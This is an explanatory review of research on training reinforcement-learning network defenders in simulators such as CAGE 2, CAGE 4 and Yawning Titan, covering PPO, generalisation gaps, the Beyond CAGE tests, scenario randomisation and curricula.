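# Training reinforcement-learning cyber defenders on varied networks and attackers to make them more robust

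## Reinforcement-learning defenders, their simulators and what robustness means

Research on autonomous cyber defence aims to build programs that respond to a network intrusion without waiting for a human analyst. Such a program reads alerts, decides which machines to inspect, clean or rebuild, and then acts. Security teams already automate part of this work with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or rebuild a machine when a known attack signature appears. Researchers would like the program to learn its own rules, and over the last five years their main method has been reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with a numerical reward. The evidence that this could work comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) wrote in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* that they knew of no defender in production whose responses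 came from reinforcement learning.

A defender trained on one simulated network against one simulated intruder may do badly when either changes. Oesch, Austria and colleagues (2024), of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, argued in *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* that security lacks the fixed rules of chess or Go, because devices join and leave a network, networks differ between organisations, and intruders change their methods. They added that researchers often test a defender in the same environment it was trained in, which in other branches of machine learning would amount to testing on the training data. One proposed remedy is to train defenders on more networks, against more attackers, or against attackers that also learn.

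### How a defender learns

The defender (often "blue agent" in the literature) and the attacker ("red agent") act on a simulated network of hosts, that is, computers and servers. Hicks, Bates and colleagues (2026) set out the usual arrangement in *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence*. At each time step the defender receives an observation, a list of numbers that might contain one bit per host for whether a detector has flagged it. The observation is partial: the attacker may control a host that no detector has flagged, and some alerts are false. The defender then chooses one action from a menu. Typical entries are:

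- *monitor*, a broad sweep of the network for suspicious activity;
- *analyse*, a closer look at one host;
- *remove*, which stops malicious processes on a host;
- *restore*, which returns a host to a known good state and interrupts whoever was using it;
- *decoy*, which sets up a fake service that legitimate users have no reason to contact.

The simulator then gives the defender a reward and the next observation. In an example from Hicks and colleagues, the reward is −2 when the attacker compromises a host, −1 when the defender restores one, and +0.1 when the defender leaves the network alone. After a set number of steps, the episode ends and the simulator resets the network. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, though training algorithms usually give later rewards slightly less weight. The defender's policy is its rule for turning observations into actions, and training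 searches for a policy with a high average return.

The environment is everything outside the defender, including the attacker. *TRIDENT* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker in the common benchmarks as "fixed logic embedded within the environment". The defender can therefore learn the attacker's habits just as it learns which server sits behind which firewall, and the reward doesn't indicate which of these patterns will still hold elsewhere.

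The algorithm that does the learning is most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI introduced in 2017. The policy is a neural network that assigns a probability to every action. PPO lets the current policy play a batch of episodes, drawing actions at random according to those probabilities. A second network estimates the return to expect from each situation, and the difference between what followed an action and that estimate is the action's advantage, A. PPO raises the probability of actions with a positive advantage and lowers the others. One batch is thin evidence, though, so it limits the size of the change. With r for the new probability of an action divided by the old one, PPO maximises the average of

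min( r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ),

where "clip" holds r between the two limits and ε is commonly 0.2. If a good action had a probability of 0.10, the policy gains nothing in that round from pushing it above 0.12. After a few passes PPO throws the batch away and plays another. Only the networks and attackers in those batches shape the policy.

Training a defender takes many episodes. In *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) trained each defender for 2.5 million steps in 100-step episodes, or 25,000 episodes. Nobody can reset a working company network that often, or let an untrained defender make mistakes on it, so training happens in simulators.

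### The simulators

The best-known simulators come from the Cyber Autonomy Gym for Experimentation (CAGE), a series of public competitions organised by The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP). TTCP is a defence research partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The CAGE simulators all run on the same software, CybORG.

*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) describes **CAGE 2**, from 2022, which has one defender and one small factory network. The network's 13 hosts are split among three subnets, which are sections of the network with firewalls between them. The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise servers and the defender's own host, and the third has three operational hosts and the operational server that the factory depends on. The defender observes 52 bits,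 four per host, and chooses from 145 actions: *sleep* (do nothing), *monitor*, and eleven that it can aim at any of the 13 hosts (*analyse*, *remove*, *restore* and eight kinds of decoy).

The attacker starts with full control, or root access, on one user machine, and the defender can never evict it from there. To spread, it has to discover hosts and their services, exploit a weakness, and escalate to root access. Once it has root access on the operational server, it can disrupt operations. *Remove* works only before the attacker has root access, while *restore* also works afterwards. CAGE 2 supplies two scripted attackers, which follow fixed rules. BLine starts with knowledge of the network (Bates and colleagues call it partial) and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts with no knowledge of the network and tries to gain root access on every host in a subnet before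 moving to the next. A third program, Sleep, does nothing and is used to test whether the defender can leave a healthy network alone.

The score in CAGE 2 is a sum of penalties. At each step the reward is

The defender's reward is −0.1 × (hosts under root control − 1) − (servers under root control) − (1 if the defender restores) − (10 if the attacker disrupts the operational server).

The "− 1" in the first bracket leaves out the attacker's foothold, which the defender cannot remove. If the attacker holds that foothold, two more user machines and one enterprise server, and the defender restores a host, then the defender loses 0.2 + 1 + 1 = 2.2 points in that step. The maximum score is zero, which a defender reaches only if the attacker never gains root access beyond its foothold and no *restore* is necessary. Kiely and colleagues evaluated the competition entries over 1,000 episodes for each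 attacker and episode length. In episodes of 100 steps, one strong entry averaged about −14 against BLine and −17 against Meander. Another did better against BLine, at about −11, but worse against Meander, at about −19.

CAGE 2 also shows that a scenario includes more than a network and an attacker. Oesch and colleagues pointed out that its defender sees every attacker action by default. They added a setting for the chance of detection and tried values they considered realistic, such as 50% for a new user account and 15% for a new process. The defender's results depended heavily on this setting.

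**CAGE 4**, from 2024, is larger and has a team of five defenders. Kiely, Ahiskali and colleagues presented it in *Exploring the Efficacy of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2025) as a test of whether several learning defenders can jointly protect an enterprise network. The rules in TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* divide a military base's network into security zones. Four defenders look after one zone each, a fifth covers the three zones of the headquarters, and a contractor's network, where the attacker always keeps a foothold, has no defender. The zones stay the same in every episode, and most of the randomness lies inside them. Each episode draws one to six servers and three to ten user machines for every zone, and one to five services for every host. A defender's observation reserves 16 places per zone and fills the empty ones with zeros.

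In CAGE 4, analysing a host or placing a decoy takes two steps, removing malicious processes takes three, and restoring a host takes five. Simulated users work on every host, occasionally set off false alerts, and sometimes let the attacker in by opening a phishing email. The team loses points when a user cannot work or reach a service and when the attacker disrupts a host. The penalties are mostly one to three points each, but ten in a zone whose mission is under way. Here too, the defenders start at zero and can only lose points. The official test runs 100 episodes of 500 steps against a single scripted attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent, which tracks the state of each host (known, scanned, user access, root access) and draws its next action from a table of probabilities for that state.

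Published scores on CAGE 4 are far below those on CAGE 2 because the episodes are longer and the network is bigger, so the scores are not directly comparable. Two defenders with public code serve as reference points. KEEP, whose policy is a graph neural network, scores −193.68, and H-MARL Expert, which divides the task among a hierarchy of policies, scores −129.53. Rice and colleagues found that the simulator deducts one point for every *restore* a defender orders. This deduction, which TTCP's penalty tables omit, accounts for 41.4% of KEEP's loss.

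**Yawning Titan**, which the UK government developed, leaves out most of this detail. *Developing Optimal Causal Cyber-Defence Agents via Cyber Security Simulation* (Andrew, Spillard and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which a network is a graph of identical nodes with a few attributes each, including a vulnerability score v between 0 and 1. An attacker of skill s, also at most 1, takes a node with probability s² / (s + 1 − v). At s = 0.5, this is 25% when v = 0.5 and 50% when v = 1. Users can change the shape of the graph, the attacker's behaviour and the defender's actions in a configuration file, so varied training is easy to set up. Bates and colleagues noticed that, because the attacker moves first in each step, neither the observation nor the reward reflects an attack if the defender cleans the node within the same step.

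**CyberWheel**, from Oesch and colleagues at Oak Ridge, falls between these in detail. It also reads its network from a configuration file, and represents routers, subnets and hosts as a graph. *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025) used one router, three subnets and five hosts in its experiments. CyberWheel's attacks follow MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of intruders' techniques. *The MAL Simulator* (Nyberg, Berglund and colleagues, 2026) compares several simulators and reports that CyberWheel's defender sees one alert bit per host and can only add or remove decoys. It also found no interface for custom attackers, although Masukawa and colleagues note that CyberWheel supports attackers trained by reinforcement learning. Nyberg and colleagues also complain that the CAGE family has no documented way to define further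 scenarios, which matters for varied training.

### Average return and the generalisation gap

A little notation makes "robust" precise. Let c be a scenario: one complete setting of the simulator, with its network, hosts, services, user activity, alerts and attacker. Let p be the training distribution, the set of scenarios that the defender meets in training with the probability of each. Chance still enters within a scenario, so J(π, c) stands for the return that policy π earns in scenario c on average over many episodes. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

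E[ J(π, c) ], with c drawn from p,

the average return over the training distribution. Varied training means a broader p. A simulator that can draw many networks does not guarantee one, however: Rice and colleagues found that KEEP's released training code replays a single network layout, although CAGE 4 offers a fresh one for every episode.

The average is known to hide rare but severe failures. If a defender scores 500 points lower in one scenario out of a hundred than in the rest, its average drops by only five points, so training gives it little incentive to improve in that scenario. Worst-case training, which relates to the argument for attackers that learn, optimizes the worst result instead of the average.

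The generalisation gap compares two averages. With q for a distribution of unseen conditions, meaning networks or attackers that the defender did not meet in training,

gap(π) = (average of J over p) − (average of J over q).

In an invented example, a defender scores −10, −12 and −14 on its three training networks, an average of −12. On three networks outside its training set, it scores −20, −27 and −31, an average of −26. The gap is −12 − (−26) = 14 points.

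A poor defender can also have a small gap. A program that does nothing might score −60 (also an invented figure) on both sets, giving a gap of zero. A large gap may arise because the unseen networks are harder to defend, not because the defender failed to generalise. One way to check is to train a second defender on those networks and test it there. If it also averages around −26, the first defender had little room to improve on them.

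### Three kinds of unseen condition

The formula does not specify q, and papers that report "generalisation" define q in quite different ways. Three cases need separate tests, because success in one is only weak evidence of success in the others.

The mildest change is **a new draw from the same distribution**. The defender trains on networks from a random generator and is then tested on another network from that generator, against the same kind of attacker. Testing this requires setting some draws aside before training and averaging the defender's results over enough of them. CAGE 4's official evaluation does this for a defender trained on the simulator's own random draws. CAGE 2's evaluation is less demanding because the network stays the same, so for a defender trained against BLine and Meander, only the simulator's random outcomes differ from training.

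A **scenario outside the distribution** is one that training could not have produced, such as one with more subnets, a different rate of false alerts, or an attacker with other priorities. Testers cannot get such a scenario by sampling from p, so they have to choose what to change, and the result holds only for the changes they tried. Rice and colleagues altered the probabilities of CAGE 4's attacker by hand so that it gained root access faster and kept returning to hosts it already held, and KEEP's score fell from −187.32 to −1115.65. A real network is also outside the distribution, in ways that its owners may be unable to list (the sim-to-real gap).

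The hardest case is **an attacker chosen because it beats this defender**. The tester freezes the defender's policy π and searches for the attacker a that minimises J(π, (n, a)) on a network n. The defender's exploitability is how much it loses against the best attacker that anyone can find. That attacker may be a neural network or a set of fixed rules, as long as the search used this defender's losses to choose it. Rice and colleagues wrote their attacker without such a search, so KEEP's result against it does not put an upper limit on how much KEEP could lose. A search that fails to find a damaging attacker does not set a limit either, since a longer or better search might find one. Testers have to repeat the search for every new defender because an attacker that does serious damage to one may be harmless to another.

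## What happens when a trained defender meets a changed network or attacker

Much of the argument over varied training goes back to one small study, *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk et al., 2022). Wolk and colleagues tested six defenders they had built for the CAGE 2 competition, without further training, on three altered networks and against one altered attacker. Their best defender had come second in the competition, so poor training does not obviously explain the losses that followed.

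### Six defenders and two attackers

All six defenders learned with PPO, but they differ in what Wolk and colleagues built around it. Their scores on the ordinary CAGE 2 network also vary widely. The scores below are the midpoints of the confidence intervals that Kiely and colleagues published for the competition. Each total is the sum of six average returns, one for each attacker (BLine and Meander) at each episode length (30, 50 and 100 steps).

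| Defender | How it works | BLine, 100 steps | Meander, 100 steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Ensemble | Several ensembles each propose an action, and the most common proposal wins | −11.4 | −19.4 | −56.9 |
| Ensemble | Several separately trained policies vote on each action | −11.9 | −20.2 | −58.7 |
| PPO with transfer learning | One policy, which starts from what a network learned in earlier training | −19.6 | −18.7 | −70.1 |
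| PPO with masking | One policy, with a filter that rules out some actions | −17.7 | −24.2 | −72.2 |
| Tuned PPO | One policy, with adjusted training settings | −17.2 | −22.9 | −74.0 |
| HPPO | A selector hands control to one of several specialised policies | −17.4 | −57.7 | −119.7 |

Wolk and colleagues' own runs gave nearly the same totals, for example −57.14 for Multi-Ensemble and −73.44 for Tuned PPO. Each total covers 360 steps, so Multi-Ensemble lost about 0.16 points per step. A defender loses a full point for each step that the attacker has root control of one server.

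Most of the six trained on one network against a mix of two attackers, BLine and Meander. Kiely and colleagues explain that a team would mix attackers because a single policy trained against one does well only against that one, but that a policy trained against all of them gives up some performance against each. An ensemble can reduce this trade-off because its members can train against different attackers and then vote.

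The mix visibly affected Multi-Ensemble's behaviour. Kiely and colleagues counted its actions and found that it set up many copies of one decoy, a fake Femitter file server, against BLine. Against Meander, it spread a wider range of decoys over the network and restored hosts more often. Both responses make sense, since BLine keeps repeating a fixed plan and Meander tries everything, but they are specific to those two programs.

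### Three altered networks

For the first test, Wolk and colleagues made three new versions of the CAGE 2 network. One swaps user machines, another swaps enterprise servers, and the third adds paths along which the attacker can spread. All three keep the original 13 hosts, so the defenders could run on them with their inputs and outputs unchanged. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (King, Bowman and Huang, 2025) reuses the three networks and describes how they differ from the original. The swaps change the order in which the simulator indexes the hosts of a subnet, and the new paths run from every machine in one subnet to two hosts in another. The defender receives no notice of any of these changes.

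Both ensembles' scores worsened by roughly 150 to 210% on the two swaps, but by only about 25% with the added paths. CAGE 2 scores are penalties, so a 150% loss means the penalty grew to two and a half times its former size. Multi-Ensemble's 25% loss is about 14 points, while a loss of 150 to 210% from the same starting total would be 86 to 120 points.

However, two of the published totals are wrong, both for the swapped network that the study calls Scenario 3. The results table gives Multi-Ensemble a total of −166.2 and a loss of 190.8%. That total is identical to the one for PPO with transfer learning, but Multi-Ensemble's own scores in the same row add up to −140.9, so its loss was about 84 points, or 147%. Ensemble's printed total is −147.2, but its scores add up to −137.2. Measured from its competition total of −58.7, its corrected loss is about 134%, slightly below the range above.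 After both corrections, there is still a large gap between the results for the swapped networks and those for the added paths.

The corrected figures also show why percentage losses should be reported alongside losses in points. On this network, PPO with transfer learning fell from about −70 to −166.2, a loss of 96 points or 137%. Its percentage loss was smaller than Multi-Ensemble's, but it lost more points and finished 25 points behind. The same loss in points is a larger percentage for a strong defender than for a weak one because the strong defender starts from a smaller penalty.

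### Why a swap does so much damage

Swapping two machines was a larger change for these defenders than opening new routes for the intruder, because of how CAGE 2 presents the network to them.

The defender's observation lists bits host by host in a fixed order, and training ties the policy's weights to positions in that list. If an alert in Enterprise1's four bits usually called for a certain response during training, the policy learns to give that response whenever the alert appears in those bits. "Restore Enterprise1" and "restore Enterprise0" are likewise separate actions, and what the policy learns about one need not carry over to the other. After a swap, the same bits describe a machine with different software and a different role in the attack, and the policy receives no input that indicates the change.

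Decoys make the problem worse. A decoy only works on a host whose operating system and free ports suit it, as Kiely and colleagues note. Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024), in *CybORG++*, a debugged version of the CAGE 2 simulator, list the decoys that each host accepts:

| Host | Operating system | Working decoys |
|---|---|---|
| User1 | Windows | Apache, Smss, Svchost, Tomcat |
| User2 | Windows | Apache, SSHd, Tomcat, Femitter |
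| User3 | Linux | SSHd, Vsftpd |
| User4 | Linux | Vsftpd |
| Enterprise0 | Linux | Apache, Tomcat, Vsftpd, Haraka |
| Enterprise1 and Enterprise2 | Windows | Femitter |

Enterprise0 has no decoy in common with the other two enterprise servers. If a defender has learned to protect Enterprise1 with Femitter, and the Linux server is now in that place, the decoy fails. The defender wastes a step and loses the delay that a working decoy would have caused. Kiely and colleagues point out that a decoy takes one step to set up, while the attacker usually needs at least two to realise that the service is fake. Multi-Ensemble was very vulnerable to this failure because it used Femitter heavily against BLine. Voting could not prevent it, since members that all learned the same layout will tend to make the same mistake.

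Some of what the defenders had learned about individual hosts may have come from faults in the simulator. Emerson and colleagues found that the original CAGE 2 code misses the attacker's exploits more often on certain hosts, and that some exploits fail on hosts where they should work. They think such bugs probably influenced the strategies defenders learned. Swapping hosts would also move these bugs, but nobody has measured how much of the loss they cause.

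The swapped networks are unlikely to be harder to defend than the original. They only rearrange the same machines, and King and colleagues' defenders that are not tied to named hosts did as well on them as on the original. When paths are added, every host keeps its place in the observation and its working decoys, so most of what the defender learned still applies. But the attacker has more ways through, so even a defender trained on that network might score below its CAGE 2 total. Some of the 25% is therefore probably due to the harder network rather than a failure to generalise.

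### A less efficient attacker

In the second test, Wolk and colleagues kept the original network and changed the attacker. Their new attacker, RandomMeander, is a less methodical variant of Meander that may waste time attacking the same host again. It should be easier to defend against, and the study's untrained baselines did perform better against it than against Meander.

Five of the six trained defenders did worse against RandomMeander. Tuned PPO fell from −22.82 to −37.54, a loss of 14.72 points or 65%, which is roughly the penalty for leaving one more server under the attacker's control for 15 steps. The baselines improved, so the trained defenders' losses must come from something they had learned rather than from RandomMeander simply being a stronger opponent.

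The likely cause is that Meander attacks in a regular order. A defender trained against Meander thousands of times can learn to predict where it will attack next, but gets little practice against an attacker that backtracks. RandomMeander then produces sequences of alerts that were rare or absent in training. An untrained baseline hasn't learned to rely on Meander's order, so it benefits from every step that the attacker wastes.

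HPPO was the exception. It was also the weakest of the six against Meander, scoring −57.7 in the competition's 100-step episodes, while none of the others scored below −25. It may have learned few useful behaviors that could fail against a new attacker and, like the baselines, may have had plenty of room to improve against a slower one. One exception can't confirm this explanation, and it isn't evidence that a hierarchy of specialists makes a defender robust.

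King and colleagues later found the opposite in the defender that beat Multi-Ensemble to first place in CAGE 2. This defender, from Cardiff University, has one specialist policy for BLine, another for Meander, and a hand-written rule that chooses between them. King and colleagues tested it against "sleepy" versions of both attackers, which follow the usual strategy but have a 50% chance of doing nothing at each step. In the worst case, Cardiff's score fell by 1,982%. Its usual score against Meander in 100-step episodes is −16.60, so a drop that large would take it to about −346. The rule had misclassified the slower Meander as BLine and chosen the wrong specialist.

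One of King and colleagues' own defenders had also trained on BLine and Meander, but with a single policy for both. It scored about 50% better against the sleepy BLine, and the same or slightly better against the sleepy Meander. A defender trained on these two attackers therefore doesn't necessarily fail against slower versions of them. The two defenders differ both in how they represent the network and in whether they have to identify the attacker first, so the comparison doesn't show why their results differed.

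### What the results can support

Training on two attackers did not fully prepare the defenders for a third, RandomMeander, even though it closely resembled one of the two. This counts against the hope that any mixture of opponents will produce a general defender. The trained defenders still beat the baselines by a wide margin against RandomMeander, and tuned PPO, which scored −37.54, kept most of its advantage.

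The results also do not show that more variety would have helped, because Wolk and colleagues' six defenders differ in architecture and training method, not in the number of training scenarios. Measuring the effect of variety would require training otherwise identical defenders on, say, one, five and fifty networks, or against one, two and ten attackers, with the same amount of training for each, and then comparing their losses on the same unseen conditions. Later work with larger mixtures of scripted attackers comes closer to such a comparison.

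The tests also covered a narrow range of unseen conditions. Wolk and colleagues wrote the RandomMeander attacker by hand, so the losses against it do not measure exploitability. All three networks have 13 hosts because these policies cannot run on a network with 14.

This leaves two possible explanations for the results of the swaps. *Evaluating Generalization Mechanisms in Autonomous Cyber Attack Agents* (2026), a paper on programs that learn to attack, cites the study as evidence that policies trained on a fixed network layout are brittle, which suggests training on more layouts. King and colleagues blame the fixed list of hosts, which in their view forces a policy to overfit to one network whatever else it learns. The study fits both explanations, because its defenders trained on a single layout and observed it through a list of named hosts. Separating the two would require changing one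 while holding the other fixed, but CAGE 2 came with only one network. *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping* (2026) has since added a generator that produces CAGE 2 networks with subnets of different sizes, though it still calls generalisation a central challenge for the field.

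## The case for training on many networks

If fixed layouts caused the losses in *Beyond CAGE*, an obvious remedy is to train defenders on many layouts, which makes memorising any one of them less useful. Suppose a defender trains on ten networks, and the server in position seven needs a Femitter decoy in only one of them. A defender that always places the decoy there loses points on the other nine. A habit that helps on every network, such as restoring a server before the attacker can move on from it, keeps earning points, so training reinforces it. In *Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks*, Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that a defender that masters a broad set of tasks can master another task from the same set without having encountered it.

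### What variety does to a memorised habit

The policy sees only its observation, o, and nobody tells it which network it is defending. When training covers several networks, the advantage that PPO works with (how much better than expected an action turned out) is therefore an average over them:

A(o, a) = sum over networks n of P(n | o) · Aₙ(o, a).

Here Aₙ(o, a) is the advantage of action a after observation o in network n, and P(n | o) is the share of occurrences of o that come from network n.

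In an example with invented figures, placing the Femitter decoy on a Windows server gains 3 points compared with the defender's usual choice, and placing it on a Linux server, where it fails, loses 1. If position seven always holds a Windows server, the advantage of placing Femitter there is +3 in every batch, and the policy soon learns to do it by habit. If position seven holds a Windows server in only a quarter of the training networks and a Linux server in the rest, the average advantage is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, so training doesn't reinforce the habit. If the observation also showed each host's operating system, the policy could instead learn to place Femitter on Windows servers in any position, which would still gain 3 points.

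The argument can fail if the observation reveals which network the defender is in, because P(n | o) is then 1 for that network and the average has only one term. Ten training networks might be easy to tell apart if each has a different number of hosts, and a large neural network can store ten separate strategies. Such a defender would do well on all ten but could still fail on an eleventh. Storing a strategy for each network gets harder as the number of networks grows, which is why that number matters so much in this debate.

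Variety in training also cannot supply information that the observation lacks. CAGE 2's 52-bit observation does not include operating systems, so shuffling the hosts behind those bits would discourage the Femitter habit without giving the defender a way to choose the right decoy. The defender might learn a compromise instead, such as restoring hosts more often. It can also still do well in training by memorising anything that stays the same in every draw, including a bug in the simulator.

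### Scenario randomisation step by step

The usual way to provide variety is scenario randomisation, which draws a new network or new settings at each training episode. The designer begins by choosing what will vary. Each setting that stays fixed is something that the defender can learn by heart:

| Setting | What a defender can memorise if it never changes |
|---|---|
| Topology: which hosts and subnets connect | The attacker's route to the most valuable server |
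| Size: the number of hosts and subnets | How many steps an intrusion takes to reach that server |
| Host roles | Which position in the observation holds the critical server |
| Services | Which decoys and exploits work on which host |
| Alert noise: missed attacks and false alarms | How far to trust an alert |
| User activity | Which logins and transfers are normal |
| Entry point | Where to look first |

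The next step is to set a range for each property that varies. In one of their comparisons, Molina-Markham and colleagues drew 2 to 5 subnets with 5 to 20 hosts each, so a network could have 10 to 100 hosts. Each value in a range also needs a probability. Equal probabilities are the simplest choice, but they make two-subnet networks as common as five-subnet ones, even if that isn't true of the networks to be defended.

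A standard policy cannot move between networks of different sizes, because the number of inputs and actions in these simulators usually depends on the number of nodes (*An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence*, 2025). CAGE 4 handles this by including empty places in the observation. Graph policies avoid the problem, and *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman, 2025) describes one that needs no retraining when the network's size changes.

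Molina-Markham and colleagues kept a standard policy but changed its observations and actions. If each action named a host, their defender would have about 3,000 actions on a network of 200 hosts. They instead used a short list of actions such as "isolate the host that the intrusion detector flagged", and a hand-written function picks the host. The observation is a list of 15 numbers about the whole network, such as the count of failed SSH logins since the defender last acted. Both lists stay the same length however many hosts there are.

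They also put rewards on a common scale, because otherwise large networks, with more hosts to lose, could dominate the average. Each task has a goal, such as luring the attacker to a decoy, and a penalty measure x. At the end of an episode, the defender receives

½ · exp(−x²), plus ½ if it met the goal.

In one version, x is the share of steps on which the defender intervened plus the share of service events that failed. If a defender intervenes on 20% of steps and 10% of service events fail, x is 0.3. The defender then earns about 0.96 if it meets the goal and 0.46 if it does not, whatever the size of the network.

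Once the ranges are set, the simulator draws a scenario, runs an episode in it, then draws another. The designer can let it draw without limit or restrict it to a fixed set of, say, 50 networks. In a run of 25,000 episodes, a defender would meet each of the 50 networks 500 times, but with unlimited draws it might never see the same network twice. A fixed set makes the networks easier to memorise, but it lets an experimenter measure the effect of each additional network.

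Last, the designer tests the frozen defender on the draws set aside earlier. A handful of draws is rarely enough. If a defender's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across networks, the standard error of its average over four unseen networks is 20/√4 = 10 points, which could hide a sizeable generalisation gap. With 100 networks, the standard error falls to 2 points.

### From robots and video games to FARLAND

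The method comes from robotics, where it is called domain randomisation. In 2017, Josh Tobin and colleagues trained an image-recognition network entirely on simulated pictures of objects on a table. They varied the colours, textures, lighting and camera position at random, and did little to make the pictures realistic. The network then located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. They argued that, with enough variety in the simulator, the real world looks to the network like one more variation.

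The best-known evidence on how much variety is needed comes from video games. In 2019, Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released Procgen, a set of 16 simple games with program-generated levels. They trained agents on sets of between 100 and 100,000 levels, for 200 million steps each, and tested them on levels from the full range. Agents trained on small sets did far better on their training levels than on new ones. In some games, closing the gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, agents with very large training sets also scored better on their training levels, so what they learned on one level was helping them on others.

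Procgen varied the number of levels while keeping the amount of practice the same, a comparison that *Beyond CAGE* lacked. But its figure of 10,000 levels may not apply to networks. A Procgen agent always sees an image of the same size, and a wall looks the same wherever it appears, whereas many network defenders see a list in which the meaning of a position changes when hosts move.

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, and the National Security Agency (NSA) brought these ideas to network defence with FARLAND, the Framework for Advanced Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Defense. In *Network Defense is Not a Game*, Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley (2021) argued against training on fixed configurations because network defence has no fixed set of rules. Oesch and colleagues later gave a similar reason. FARLAND therefore lets designers configure the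 hosts, users, security goals and intruders, and train a defender on increasingly complex scenarios. It also includes attackers that manipulate what the defender observes.

FARLAND was at first more a proposal for how to train defenders than a test of whether such training works. A later poster on its second version, *Generating Experiences for Autonomous Network Defense*, reported that defenders could master a fairly complex task by working through tasks of varying difficulty. It called the evidence preliminary and said only that this approach "may result in more robust policies". The 2025 experiments by Molina-Markham and colleagues build on the same software.

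### Curricula and unsupervised environment design

Drawing scenarios at random can waste much of the training. On a large network with an effective attacker, an untrained defender may lose every episode whatever it does. All its actions then look equally bad, and PPO has nothing to reinforce. The problem is worst when the reward comes only at the end of an episode. Hicks and colleagues suggest starting with small, simple networks and moving to larger ones as training proceeds, an ordering called a curriculum.

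Molina-Markham and colleagues adjust the range of training conditions according to the defender's results. When its average score reaches a set level, the simulator raises the upper limits on the number of hosts and subnets, the variety of user behaviour and several other settings. If the score drops too far, the simulator reduces those limits again. The minimums don't change, so the defender still trains on small networks as larger ones are added. OpenAI used a similar rule in 2019 to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube, widening the range of simulated conditions as the hand improved.

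Molina-Markham and colleagues tested whether the order of tasks mattered by comparing this curriculum with two other ways of choosing tasks from the same set. One drew every setting uniformly at random. The other started from an arbitrary task and, each time the defender mastered the current task, changed one setting by the smallest possible amount, in no particular direction. With the same computing budget, the difficulty-based curriculum produced defenders that mastered harder tasks on larger networks. Uniform draws mostly gave tasks of medium difficulty. The small undirected changes led to higher average rewards, but on easier tasks, so average reward during training is a poor guide to which defender is more capable.

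All of this relies on people knowing what makes a scenario difficult. More hosts may mean more to defend, but they may also slow the attacker down. Unsupervised environment design hands the choice to a second process, which looks for scenarios that the learner can still improve on. Michael Dennis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020, in a paper that *Network Defense is Not a Game* cites. They measured the room for improvement as regret:

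regret(π, c) = (best return that any policy can earn in scenario c) − J(π, c).

The best possible return is unknown, so their method trains a second learner and uses its return as an estimate. A scenario generator, also trained by reinforcement learning, receives a reward equal to the second learner's return minus the first's. Suppose the method were applied to network defence, with these invented scores. On one network, the second defender scores −20 and the first scores −50, so the generator receives a reward of 30 and will produce more networks like it. On another, the attacker starts with control of every server and both defenders score −200, so the reward is zero and does not encourage the generator to produce similar networks.

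Dennis and colleagues avoided simply rewarding the generator for making the learner fail, since it could then fill the training with hopeless scenarios like the second network. They proved that if all three programs reach an equilibrium, the learner's policy has the smallest possible worst-case regret over the scenarios that the generator can make. But training may stop well short of an equilibrium, and the guarantee doesn't cover networks that the generator cannot make.

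### What the experiments on defenders found

Four experiments with defenders bear on the argument, though they differ a good deal in how directly they test it.

Acuto, Maskell and D. (2023), in *Defending the unknown*, asked whether defenders trained on artificial networks could protect realistic ones. They used Yawning Titan and took the realistic networks from parts of an existing computer network. Each defender trained on one artificial network and then moved, without retraining, to one realistic network with the same number of nodes. Each used a different learning algorithm, either PPO or one of two common alternatives, A2C and DQN.

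| Nodes | Algorithm | Connections in training | Connections in the realistic network | Change in average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | A2C | 113 | 21 | Nearly doubled |
| 55 | PPO | 730 | 54 | Fell from about 4,500 to about 1,500 |
| 60 | DQN | 901 | 62 | Rose from about 300 to nearly 1,000 |

The scores do not support Acuto and colleagues' conclusion that defenders can move to realistic networks "with minimal loss of performance". The DQN defender's penalty more than tripled. The PPO defender's penalty fell, but most likely because the realistic network was easier to defend, since on its training network it had done little better than a program that acts at random. All three defenders did beat the random program on the realistic networks, so some of what they had learned was still useful. Nobody trained a defender on the realistic networks for comparison, so it is unclear how much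 better they could have done. Each defender trained on only one network, so the results show how well training on a single network transfers, much as those in *Beyond CAGE* did, but not whether adding more networks helps.

In a master's thesis at San José State University, *Autonomous Network Defence Using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning and Self-Play*, Campbell (2022) trained an attacker and a defender against each other with PPO and added a curriculum of different network topologies. *A Curriculum Framework for Autonomous Network Defense using Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a conference paper with the same set-up, compares this curriculum with training on a fixed topology. It concludes that the curriculum raised the defender's win rate by exposing it to more challenging environments over time. This supports varied training, but the networks also changed in difficulty and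 the attackers were learning too, so the defender could have gained from any of these.

In a more demanding test, Molina-Markham and colleagues trained one defender only on denial-of-service attacks, in which the attacker floods a server with traffic until users can't reach it. They trained another on a curriculum of networks and attacks that included data theft and ransomware but no flood from a single machine. They then tested both against a single-machine flood on a network of 200 hosts, over 100 episodes. The defender trained on the curriculum did better, even though the other had trained on that attack.

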